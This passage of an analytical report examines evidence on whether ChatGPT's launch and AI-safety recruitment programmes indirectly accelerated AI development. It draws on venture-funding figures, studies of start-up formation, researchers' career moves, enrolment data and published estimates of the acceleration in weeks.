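|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | United States | 12% | Crunchbase | Tech Brew |
| 2023, to September | United States | 26% | Crunchbase | Tech Brew |
| July–September 2025 | World | 46% | Crunchbase | The Star |
| All of 2025 | World | 53% | WIPO | The Straits Times |
| January–June 2026 | World | 77% | WIPO | The Straits Times |
| July–September 2026 | World | 64% | Crunchbase | Rzeczpospolita |
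| July–September 2026 | World | 55% | CB Insights | Kommersant |

In the last two rows, Crunchbase and CB Insights agree almost exactly on how much AI companies raised ($102 billion and $103 billion) but disagree on how much other companies raised. AI's share before ChatGPT is also uncertain. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound* puts it at about 20%, while Rzeczpospolita, also citing WIPO, gives about 27% for late 2022. On any of these figures, the share has at least doubled.

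Much of the recent money went directly to frontier developers. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion. Together they received about a third of all venture capital and 46% of the venture capital that went to AI. Their share varies widely from quarter to quarter because a few deals are very large. In the first quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and Elon Musk's company xAI $20 billion, which together made up about half of the worldwide total. In the third quarter, OpenAI raised $10 billion, about 5% of the total, and Anthropic wasn't among the four largest recipients. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's $13 billion had made up 13% of venture funding.

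The number of AI deals meanwhile fell by 21%, so investors were putting more money into fewer companies. According to the National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), 27 companies took about a third of all venture capital in the third quarter. In the United States, AI companies received 86% of the $412.7 billion invested in the first half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Fundraising was also concentrated, with five venture firms raising 73% of all new money for venture funds in the first quarter (PitchBook, 2026). A demonstration that convinces a few dozen people could therefore affect a large share of venture investment.

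It is still hard to infer the effect of ChatGPT's launch from these totals, because by 2026 investors could look at several years of sales. A fund that bought shares in Anthropic that year was probably responding to the company's revenue, which had grown by tens of billions of dollars, and not to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

### Estimating what ChatGPT changed

Suppose the number of new companies rises from 100 to 130 a month in industries where ChatGPT is useful, and from 100 to 110 in industries where it isn't. A **difference-in-differences** study uses the smaller rise to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. It subtracts 10 from 30 and attributes the remaining 20 companies a month to ChatGPT.

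This method works only if both groups would have grown equally without ChatGPT. Economists can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups grew equally before the launch. ChatGPT must also have had no effect on the second group. Suppose both groups would have reached 120 without ChatGPT, but it led ten founders to switch from the second group to the first. The numbers would again be 130 and 110, and the method would again give an increase of 20, although the total number of new companies hadn't changed.

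Carta's figures allow a rough estimate of how much ChatGPT increased funding for AI start-ups. Funding for other start-ups fell by 54%. If AI start-ups would have seen the same fall without ChatGPT, they would have raised about $220 million in the quarter instead of $754 million, a difference of about $535 million. This estimate may be too high, because investors may have diverted some of that money from other start-ups. Investors also negotiate for months before a deal closes, so many of the deals of early 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT came out.

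Hentschel (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI on Venture Capital Investment Decisions*, found no boost to AI funding from ChatGPT's launch. It examined 635 investments in German AI companies between 2013 and May 2024. Those made after the launch were about 22% smaller, allowing for a general upward trend, the investor's location, the funding stage and the industry, but the evidence for this is weak by the usual statistical standards. Investments in other German companies also shrank, and the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error for that difference runs from AI investments doing about 14% worse than the others to about 38% better, so a considerable boost remains possible.

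Hentschel's study is a bachelor's thesis and deserves very little weight. Hentschel warns that it can't support causal conclusions, because AI companies differ from other companies in too many ways. The abstract also says the monthly number of AI deals rose by 62%, but the thesis's own calculation gives 87%. Deals with other companies rose by even more. The result is mainly useful as an example of how the average deal can shrink while investors make more deals.

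In *AI as a Signal* (2025), Cogliati, another student, compared start-up funding after the release of ChatGPT with funding after the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network on which ChatGPT runs. Funding for AI start-ups surged after ChatGPT, especially in later rounds, but there was no general surge after the Transformer paper. Cogliati suggests that the paper was too technical for investors to see its commercial value. This fits the idea that investors respond more to publicity than to technical merit, but another difference is that by 2022 the technology worked well enough to sell.

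### New companies in the United States and China

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, asked whether generative AI led Americans to start more companies. To estimate how useful AI is in each industry, they used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, matched those tasks to occupations, and looked at each industry's mix of occupations. After the launch of ChatGPT and similar tools, the number of new companies rose over 20% more in industries where AI's usefulness was above the median than in those where it was below. The effect appeared in early 2023 and grew over time, and there was no sign of it beforehand.

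The 20% figure comes from data on narrowly defined industries. Bena and colleagues used monthly government data on about 20 broad sectors and found that applications to register a business rose only 3.8% more in the exposed sectors, or 5.5% more for corporations. Broad sectors mix exposed and unexposed industries, which would make a real effect look smaller, but the gap is wide enough to make the 20% figure doubtful.

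The Claude conversations are also from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. If an industry had many new companies for some other reason, and their staff used Claude a lot, the start-ups would have caused the industry's high measured exposure, rather than resulting from it. This is probably not a large problem, because older measures of exposure rank the industries in much the same order.

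*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts the new companies in 166,156 hexagons of China, each about five square kilometres. It treats a hexagon as exposed if anybody there filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, on the reasoning that people who already understand AI are quicker to use it. About 6% of the hexagons were exposed. After ChatGPT's launch, they gained about five more companies per quarter than other hexagons in the same city. Across all 10,183 exposed hexagons, this comes to about 51,000 companies a quarter, or 6% of all new companies in China. Small companies accounted for the whole increase, while the number of new large ones fell.

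A few very busy hexagons strongly influence this result. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, the increase fell from five companies per hexagon to between 2.5 and 3.7. The lower figure would equal about 3% of new companies instead of 6%.

The surge may also partly reflect the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, since business districts may have recovered faster than other parts of the same city. Catering and entertainment were among the industries that gained, which fits the end of lockdowns at least as well as it fits AI. However, Cai and colleagues found no comparable surge in hexagons with many patents unrelated to AI. Those areas would presumably have benefited from the reopening too, so it is unlikely to explain everything.

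### Solo founders and existing start-ups

Some of the new activity is very small in scale. On Product Hunt, a website where people launch digital products, launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches and found that, by 2025, launches by single founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

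However, teams had ChatGPT too, so the comparison shows which group responded more but doesn't capture any excitement that encouraged both equally. Kim and colleagues also found that much of the growth came from short-lived projects, and that teams took a rising share of the top places in the site's rankings. Small products that their makers soon abandon probably do little to make AI more capable.

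Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups that already existed when ChatGPT came out. They estimated each company's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do, from the jobs its staff held just before the launch. After the launch, a fully exposed start-up was 21% more likely to receive venture capital than one with no exposure, and it raised about 50% more money in total.

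Those percentages compare two extremes that hardly occur. The average start-up had an exposure of 31%, and companies typically differed from that average by about 10 percentage points. An exposure 10 points higher corresponds to a roughly 2% higher chance of funding and 4% more money.

Gupta and colleagues also studied 8,208 venture capital firms. Those that had invested mainly in exposed markets made 7% to 8% more first investments after ChatGPT's launch, but the average investment was about 12% smaller, and the total amount did not change significantly. If ChatGPT had mainly made these investors more optimistic, they would probably have spent more. But the study compares venture firms with one another, so it would not detect optimism that affected all of them. It also measures how much start-ups could use AI in their own work, which is weak evidence of investors' enthusiasm for companies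 that sell AI.

### ChatGPT as a tool

The main flaw in all these studies, as evidence of indirect acceleration, is that they measure two effects of ChatGPT together. ChatGPT showed people what language models could do, and it also made starting a company cheaper, because it could write a founder's code, advertisements and draft contracts for almost nothing. Only the reaction to the news of what the models could do counts as indirect acceleration. Someone who had known this for years might still have founded a company in 2023 because it had become affordable.

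Several of their findings suggest that the tool effect was large. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, fully exposed start-ups cut their staff by about 8% and made 64% more code contributions to GitHub. In China, new companies had fewer shareholders and smaller management teams, and more of the founders were starting their first company. In the United States, the new companies spread to regions with little venture capital, and founders advertised their technical skills more and their fundraising skills less. An investment craze would more likely have had the opposite effect.

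Gupta and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on Amazon's cloud service, which let start-ups rent computers instead of buying them. Venture capitalists responded to that saving, too, by making more and smaller investments, and few people would attribute this to excitement about the technology.

The evidence for a demonstration effect on investors is mostly anecdotal, but some of it is quite convincing. AptEdge, a Californian start-up founded in 2019, helps customer service teams find answers in company documents. Its chief executive, Aakrit Prasad, told Dowd that investors in early 2023 didn't "even want to meet" founders without generative AI. The core of AptEdge's product was an older kind of machine learning, and generative AI was only the last step, "but investors wanted to see that". AptEdge raised $11 million. ChatGPT evidently changed what these investors wanted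 to fund, though we don't know whether they would otherwise have spent the same money on something else.

To separate the effect of news about ChatGPT from the effect of using it, a researcher needs people who heard the news but couldn't use the tool. China is a poor test. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT there, but Cai and colleagues report that Chinese developers and companies reached it within weeks through foreign accounts and other workarounds, and Baidu and Alibaba soon launched substitutes. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, but only for about a month, which is too short to affect how many companies people start.

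OpenAI's video generator Sora offers a better test. OpenAI showed it in February 2024 but did not open it to the public until that December, so for almost ten months most founders and investors could react to its videos but could not make their own. A researcher could compare funding for video start-ups with funding for similar software companies during those months and after the release. If funding for video start-ups rose 10% relative to the others before the release, and the total rise reached 25% afterwards, the 10% would be an estimate of the demonstration effect and the remaining 15 points would be an upper estimate of the tool effect.

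Even this design has weaknesses. Investors might have anticipated the tool's release, and other companies already offered video generators. Sora might also have deterred investors from funding start-ups that would have to compete with OpenAI, even if the demonstration helped OpenAI raise money. The researcher would need to track investment in large developers as well. None of the studies described here uses such a design.

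An essay is a clearer case of persuasion than an AI product, which people can also use for work such as writing software. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. It argued from past trends that AI could plausibly match human experts by 2027 and that companies would build computing clusters costing more than $100 billion. He also started an investment fund of the same name, which the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 was managing more than $1.5 billion. The essay very likely helped him raise this money, since he was in his early twenties and had no record as a professional investor.

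It's much less clear that the essay brought new money into AI. The fund's early backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who were already well-known AI investors and might have put the money into AI anyway. The fund also trades in listed shares, and when it buys them, the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. A higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later, but this effect is far weaker than that of investing $1.5 billion in a laboratory.

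### From start-ups to frontier developers

Very few of the new companies try to build frontier AI. Bena and colleagues searched company websites and other public sources for start-ups whose products depend on generative AI. Only 1.3% of these develop core models or infrastructure, while 57% sell AI products for particular industries or tasks. About 44% depend heavily on other companies' models, and a further 51% use them to a meaningful extent. Similarly, in China, only about a sixth of the additional companies had any connection with building AI, even though Cai and colleagues included data services and computing in that category.

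These start-ups pay the companies that build the models. Sawmills, one of the firms Bena and colleagues examined, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT models and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot to plan, write and debug its software. Bena and colleagues also counted the AI tools that start-ups named in blogs, job advertisements and interviews. OpenAI's products accounted for 49% of the mentions, Anthropic's for 22% and Google's for 6%. The rest were GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, which rely largely on models from the same few developers. These counts don't measure spending on models, which start-ups rarely publish.

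In a made-up example, a start-up raises $10 million and spends a tenth of it on access to a frontier developer's models. If running the models costs the developer half of that $1 million, it has $500,000 left for research and new computers. An investor who put the $10 million directly into the developer would have given it 20 times as much to spend.

The 2026 totals support the same conclusion. AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $268 billion in the first nine months of the year. If they had spent a tenth of this on models, the developers would have received about $27 billion, compared with the $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised directly. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the $268 billion went to companies that build data centres or train their own models, and start-ups spread their spending over several years. However, the totals exclude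 what start-ups spend on models from their own revenue, which could eventually exceed what they spend from investment.

Application start-ups can also slow frontier developers slightly by competing with them for engineers. A programmer who leaves Anthropic to found a company that sells AI to dentists brings Anthropic some revenue but no longer works on its models.

When developers look for investment, they can point to growing sales, some of which come from start-ups spending venture capital. The same dollar can then appear in the records twice, as an investment in the start-up and as revenue for the developer, and that revenue may help persuade someone to invest in the developer too. If venture funding stopped, developers would lose some of their customers at the same time as their investors.

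## Publication records and interviews on who changed career

Papers carry names and dates, so a database of them can show roughly when a scientist began to write about language models and what they wrote about before. It can't show why they changed subject, or whether they would have done so a year later anyway. It also has no record of what scientists do after they join a company and stop publishing, and they may do more to speed up AI than people who stay at universities.

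Company secrecy widens the gap. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for 19.3% of papers on language models from 2018 to 2022, but only 13.0% between January and early September 2023. Part of the drop reflects a surge in university papers. Even so, Google's share nearly halved just as it was hurrying to release a chatbot, so anyone relying on paper counts would have concluded that Google was losing interest.

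### Newcomers to language-model research

Movva and colleagues found 16,979 papers on language models among 418,000 in computer science and statistics. In 2023, 49.5% of the first authors had never before co-authored a paper on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. That share was up from 41% in 2022 and had last been so high in 2018, when BERT, a language model from Google, and similar systems first became useful for many tasks. Among last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, the share of newcomers rose from 29% to 39% between 2022 and 2023.

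Many newcomers were arriving before ChatGPT, so the rise from 41% to 49.5% matters more here than the 49.5% alone. There were 2,746 new first authors in 2023. If their share had stayed at 41% and the same number of experienced authors had published, there would have been about 1,950. The rise amounts to roughly 800 people, though ChatGPT may have attracted some of the other newcomers too.

Only 57% of the newcomers had published in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. The rest had no earlier papers in the database, and many were presumably students who had to pick some first topic. Those who came from another field often kept working partly in it. Newcomers wrote more about applications of ChatGPT, images and the natural sciences, while experienced NLP authors wrote more about reasoning and about compressing large models into small ones. A security researcher who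 tests whether ChatGPT can find software bugs counts as a newcomer in these figures, but hasn't changed career and may not have made AI any more capable.

Many people seem to have entered the field through joint projects, though a sociologist who joins one usually stays in sociology. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (Li, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) compared 59,293 papers on language models with samples of other papers. After ChatGPT's launch, teams writing language-model papers in computer science and social science drew on a wider mix of institutions and departments, relative to the other papers.

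### Where language researchers publish

NLP researchers have traditionally published at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In a much larger study from July 2026, *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) examined whether they were moving to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, where the GPT-3 paper and many other well-known language-model papers appeared. Jurgens started with 142,000 papers published since 2010, used a language model to pick out the 63,000 on NLP, and followed 4,181 established authors.

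Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the average author's share of papers at the main ACL conferences fell by 19.2 percentage points. Most of that share moved to *Findings*, a newer ACL series for papers that just miss the main conference, where the average share rose by 14.8 points. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 points. The shift began between 2020 and 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started it, though GPT-3 might have.

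Jurgens then separated changes of habit from changes of topic. Authors change habit if, for example, they used to send a tenth of their translation papers to machine-learning conferences and now send a fifth. They change topic if they give up translation for a subject whose papers have always gone to those conferences. Changes of habit explained 58% of the gain at the machine-learning conferences, while the ACL family's overall loss came mainly from changes of topic.

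The 58% is probably too high because it comes from a coarse classification that puts about three quarters of the papers under "artificial intelligence". An author who switched from studying grammar to studying ChatGPT would stay in that category, and the calculation would count any resulting change of conference as habit. When Jurgens sorted the papers into 50 finer topics, authors who had moved away from ACL had changed their topics noticeably more than those who stayed. He still judged habit to be the larger part of the gain.

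Papers at machine-learning conferences received 75% to 118% more citations than similar papers at ACL conferences, so an ambitious researcher might also move without any change of interests. Younger researchers are moving faster. The share who placed most of their first three papers at machine-learning conferences rose from 5% among people who began publishing on NLP in 2019 to 21% among those who began in 2024. Researchers who move may meet more people from frontier developers, but changing conferences does not increase the number of people in the field.

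Jurgens began with 5,403 established authors and dropped the 1,222 who published nothing on NLP after 2020, since they had no conferences to compare. The group he dropped is more interesting for indirect acceleration than the group he kept. Some of them will have retired or changed subject. Others must have gone to companies that don't let them publish, but nobody has traced how many.

### Drawn to AI or driven out of another subject

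A computer-vision researcher who takes up language models because they look exciting is *drawn* to them. A doctoral student whose thesis loses its point when ChatGPT appears is *driven* out of the old topic. Both moves look the same in a database of papers, but the difference matters for estimating what would have happened otherwise. The vision researcher still had other work worth doing, while the student, who was already working on AI, no longer did.

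In 2025 Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, who often described being driven out of their research. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, said that ChatGPT made the problems many researchers were working on disappear "in a day". At a conference the following week, people asked one another what was left to work on. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, saw older students who had already begun their dissertations "pivot hard", and some students formed support groups.

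Hardly anyone seems to have left. Dugan knew nobody who quit, only people who dragged their feet or became cynical. A student who told the Texas professor Ray Mooney about thinking of dropping out for industry decided to stay. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) addressed researchers in this "existential crisis" and argued that plenty of useful work remained, for instance on realistic tests and on uses with little data. Researchers who followed this advice would still study language models, but might do little to make the best ones stronger.

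The clearest case of ChatGPT redirecting people towards building models comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing them. Nazneen Rajani worked on its research team, where people had mostly chosen their own projects. Within about two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, her manager told her that the company had dismissed some of the team and that the rest would either train new models or turn existing ones into assistants like ChatGPT. She helped to reproduce ChatGPT in the open, and that work led to the first investment in her own start-up. Beltagy's institute also began building language models from scratch, because ChatGPT had shown how far ahead OpenAI was. In both places, ChatGPT changed what experienced people worked on within weeks or months. How long they would otherwise have waited is unknown, but GPT-3 had been out for two and a half years without having this effect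 on Hugging Face's research team.

Other researchers changed career in response to the longer trend in AI. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked entries for a public ranking of language models and noticed that the winning entries increasingly used old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Before GPT-3 appeared, he concluded that such systems would become powerful. He now works at Anthropic, a move that can't be attributed to any single product launch.

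Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees described a cycle that had repeated for decades. An important paper appears, and many researchers rush to apply its method to every available task, which one interviewee called "following the bandwagon". After a few years the easy results run out, and researchers turn to the method's flaws or look for something new. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. Some interviewees had done bandwagon work early in their careers as a safe bet alongside riskier projects. So young researchers may respond most strongly to a demonstration, but some of what they do in response may be work that others could easily do.

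The bandwagon also has drawbacks. One interviewee complained that when everybody "collapses on this one approach", they abandon all the others, and another knew linguists who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Dugan thought the main NLP conference of December 2023 had more people than good research ideas. In a field that crowded, adding researchers probably increases progress much less than proportionally.

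Both sets of interviews were mostly with researchers who had stayed in the field. Gururaja and colleagues required at least three publications, which excluded most beginners and anyone who had left early, and Quanta Magazine's interviewees were recalling events from years before. Neither group can represent someone who gave up linguistics in 2023 and now trains models at a company under a confidentiality agreement. NLP also shouldn't be treated as representative of every field. ChatGPT had not solved the central problems of computer vision or computer security, so the newcomers from those subjects in 2023 were more likely drawn in than driven out of their old fields.

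### Doctoral applicants and moves to companies

There is little direct evidence on why students choose AI. Applications do show how many want to enter computing, the broader field, and those to American doctoral programmes have risen steeply. At 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, applications from abroad rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and those from Americans rose from 4,444 to 6,419. The total grew by 78% in the three years after ChatGPT's launch.

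These figures cover all of computing, and they count applications rather than applicants. When competition gets harder, each candidate tends to apply to more universities, so the number of applicants may have grown much less. The number of students who started a computer-science doctorate at these departments fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446. More interest doesn't produce more researchers if universities lack places or students can't get visas, though it may produce somewhat better ones, since departments have more applicants to choose from.

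The share of new computing PhDs who went into industry hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, rising from 60.4% to 61.4%, although many people suspect that companies are leaving universities short of researchers. The number of computer-science doctorates grew by half over those five years, so companies did hire many more people. Most of these graduates must have begun their studies before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have influenced their choice of subject, but it may have influenced their choice of employer.

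According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of departments lost at least one member of their teaching staff in 2025. This is weak evidence of moves to AI companies, because a large department loses somebody in most years, to retirement or to another university, and the survey's summary doesn't give their destinations. The 6.6% fall in the number of assistant professors is stronger evidence, because they are early in their careers and unlikely to be retiring.

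### The fall in computing enrolment

Undergraduate enrolment in computer science has fallen sharply in the United States, though it should be at a record if impressive AI simply attracted students to computing. *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (Higher Ed Dive, 2026) reports preliminary National Student Clearinghouse figures for autumn 2026, when computer science enrolment at American four-year colleges was 12.4% lower than a year before. Engineering and the health professions both grew by more than 6%. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) puts the two-year fall at 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students.

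The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) put the previous autumn's four-year total at about 606,000, so a 12.4% fall would mean about 75,000 fewer students. The final figure may differ, because only 46% of institutions had reported by October.

Some students have only moved to a degree with a different name. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* describes an earlier survey of 130 universities in which 62% reported falling enrolment in computer science, but AI programmes grew at 56% of institutions. At Berkeley, data science has kept growing while computer science shrinks. These moves can't explain the whole decline, because Government Technology reports that applications to Berkeley's three computing majors combined were also slightly below their peak, and the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment*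 (2026) showed nearly all the popular computing majors in decline.

The job market is the most likely reason for the decline in computer-science majors. Szymon Rusinkiewicz, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* that much of the earlier growth came from a belief that the degree almost guaranteed a job in technology. By 2024, unemployment among recent computer-science graduates was 7%, one of the highest rates for any degree. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, said in KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) that students see news of layoffs and "see the rise of AI like we do". He also mentioned the shortage of foreign students, which has more to do with visas, particularly at graduate level.

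A company that shows its model writing good code can therefore attract investors while putting off students, who see the model as a future competitor. Enrolment in computing nevertheless kept growing until autumn 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's launch. It began to fall as AI took over more of the tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

The fall in student numbers probably does little to slow frontier AI. If one in a thousand (a made-up proportion) of the 75,000 missing students would have gone into frontier research, the loss is 75 people over several years, most of whom wouldn't have been ready before about 2030. Students who avoid a subject because jobs are scarce are also less likely to have become researchers in it. Frontier developers can hire physicists, mathematicians and engineers, as they always have, and they use their own models for a growing share of the programming.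 The decline is better evidence about what ordinary students want than about the few hundred people these companies compete to hire.

### Recruitment through concern about risk

Warnings about AI can bring people into the field just as demonstrations do. From either, a talented student may learn that AI may soon be extremely important, and then decide to help build it or join a company that does. Training programmes for safety researchers give participants skills and contacts as well as the warning. The question is how many of the people these programmes recruit end up speeding up AI.

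Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, describes the closest thing to a proper survey of motives. In 2023 her employer, the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. It asked what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group among their four main influences, a fifth named the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Overall, 60% named something her team was funding.

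The funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through organisations it supported, so the 60% is probably too high. A bigger problem for the present question is that the survey would not normally have included somebody who read Yudkowsky, became fascinated and now makes models more capable. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that such efforts have no effect on careers. Neel Nanda told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships led him to Anthropic instead, and he now does safety research at Google DeepMind.

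A commenter on Bergal's post went further, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk. If one counts these foundings, the commenter wrote, such recruitment "has probably been strongly net negative to date". Irving's move to DeepMind, which helped turn that company towards large language models, is a smaller example of the same effect.

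Habryka replied that anyone who counts the companies as a cost must count the benefits just as broadly. Because people worried about AI early and in public, a community now has a long record of taking the problem seriously, and others turn to it for ideas. He thought this might be worth more than the acceleration, but he also found it "pretty plausible" that the total was negative. Bergal was more confident, and thought that without the movement the world would face the same risks more blindly, and that slower progress would not have gained the world much time.

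They are right that the critic can't count only one side. But their reply also depends on how soon people would have begun to worry about powerful AI without DeepMind and OpenAI. If others would have built it almost as soon, perhaps others would also have begun to worry about it almost as soon, once the systems became impressive. Bergal assumes that the companies were largely replaceable and the safety movement largely was not. That may be true, since companies have a commercial reason to build AI and far fewer people earn money by worrying about it, but she gives no evidence for it.

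Bergal's argument about the present is stronger. In 2010 very few people wanted to start a company to build human-level AI, so one more founder could matter a great deal. Now the frontier developers have plenty of money and applicants, so a person who joins them through a safety programme will usually displace someone nearly as good.

Figures are available on the careers of people trained by MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in safety research with experienced mentors. Another commenter quoted the programme's analysis of its alumni, in which 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on making AI more capable. Somebody from MATS later gave a lower ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs, eight to one, from data that follow alumni over time. The commenters don't explain the difference, but people may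 well move towards capabilities work as their careers go on.

Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much each kind of researcher adds. The person from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten, because so few people work on safety. The first commenter to cite the figures made the same point with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But 5% more people are then making AI more capable, which leaves safety researchers less time. The better ratio is a gain only if the additional safety researchers make up for the lost time.

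Job titles are also a poor guide to what somebody's work achieves. Christiano's team at OpenAI would have counted as safety researchers, and their method went into ChatGPT. One critic in the discussion feared that much of today's alignment work similarly makes current models reliable enough to sell without solving the problems of much more powerful ones. Habryka therefore prefers to judge programmes by where they send people. He expects a programme to do harm if it mostly supplies staff to organisations with strong incentives to build more powerful AI, and to do good if it puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By that test, a safety job at a frontier developer could count against a programme, although it counts as a success in the MATS figures.

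## Numerical estimates of indirect effects compared with direct work

Few people have tried to express indirect acceleration in weeks. Habryka and Christiano did so in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought ChatGPT's launch led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano at first called "totally unreasonable". After both wrote out their assumptions, they roughly agreed on the amount of investment, but their estimates of the acceleration in weeks still differed by a factor of about five.

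### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka reached his figure in steps, all of them guesses:

| Step | Habryka's guess |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI in 2023 | $200–500 billion |
| Typical change from year to year | 50% of the total, or $100–250 billion |
| Part of that change that depends on how well products do | half, or $50–125 billion |
| Part due to ChatGPT | $10 billion, or 8–20% of the line above |

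About $100 billion of the total was for new companies, and the rest was what firms such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI internally. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. He readily accepted that investment might have risen by $10 billion, which is only 2% to 5% of such a total. He guessed that a rise of that size would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted a single year. The money formula, *a · x · D*, gives a similar estimate of four to nine days for a one-year rise if *a* (how strongly progress responds to money) is 0.5. Christiano thought that the launch had also sped up AI progress in other ways, so his overall estimate was one to four weeks.

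Habryka estimated an acceleration of 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go to companies trying to build general AI, and he had long guessed that a dollar spent on that work speeds up AI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. He therefore multiplied the effect by three to five. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, and that the new money would attract more investment.

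Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks gives only 3 to 10 weeks, so a good part of Habryka's estimate must come from the race. A 10% chance of a race that brings powerful AI forward by 60 weeks would add six weeks to the expected acceleration. Including that possibility is reasonable, but a single launch doesn't provide enough evidence to check the 10% figure.

Christiano argued that ChatGPT brought public attention forward by at most the 15 weeks until GPT-4. If so, both estimates can be roughly tested by dividing them by 15 weeks, which gives the pass-through, or how far powerful AI moved forward as a share of how far public attention did. One to four weeks implies a pass-through of 7% to 27%, while Habryka's range implies 53% to 107%. The top of Habryka's range would require the launch to have moved powerful AI by more than it moved public attention, which is possible only if it also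 brought forward something slower, such as chip factories. The 15 weeks may be too low, though, and a higher figure would reduce all these percentages.

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, the safety researchers' method. On his figures, RLHF would therefore have sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how fast it had gained users, but user numbers are only indirect evidence of what investors did.

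### Dividing up the credit

Before the two agreed on what counted as investment, Christiano had objected more generally that investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to pay, the surprising success of the Transformer, and much else. If somebody credits each of these with a large share of the total, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

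He then pointed out a flaw in his own objection. Suppose that 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Their effects partly cancel, so total investment typically swings by much less than $1,000 billion. The typical swing, or *standard deviation*, is the square root of the sum of the squared effects (the *variances*). The sum is 100 × 10² = 10,000, so the standard deviation is $100 billion. Each cause explains just 1% of the variance, although its effect is a tenth of the typical swing. Many more causes can therefore have $10 billion effects than simple addition suggests.

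This helps Habryka's argument more than he seems to have noticed. He spoke of shares of variance but calculated with dollars. If investment typically swings by $100 billion to $250 billion and products account for half the variance, products' part of the swing is $71 billion to $177 billion. An independent cause worth $10 billion then has to explain only 0.3% to 2% of the variance due to products, rather than 8% to 20%.

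The causes of an AI boom aren't independent, however. ChatGPT needed a strong base model, fast chips and a decision to launch it. If any one of these were missing, the whole $10 billion would disappear, so each has an effect of $10 billion, and the three effects add up to three times the actual total. An executive deciding whether to launch can ignore this problem, because the decision only requires comparing the world with the launch and the world without it. But it is wrong to add up the harm from a list of products, or from every engineer who was indispensable to one of them.

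The dispute over the statistics reflected an older disagreement about how much chance shapes history. Christiano said that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to see history as more random. If chips, money and the general state of research determine when AI arrives, other events would have made up for the absence of any particular launch. The more chance matters, the larger the estimated effect of a single launch can be.

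### Later investment figures

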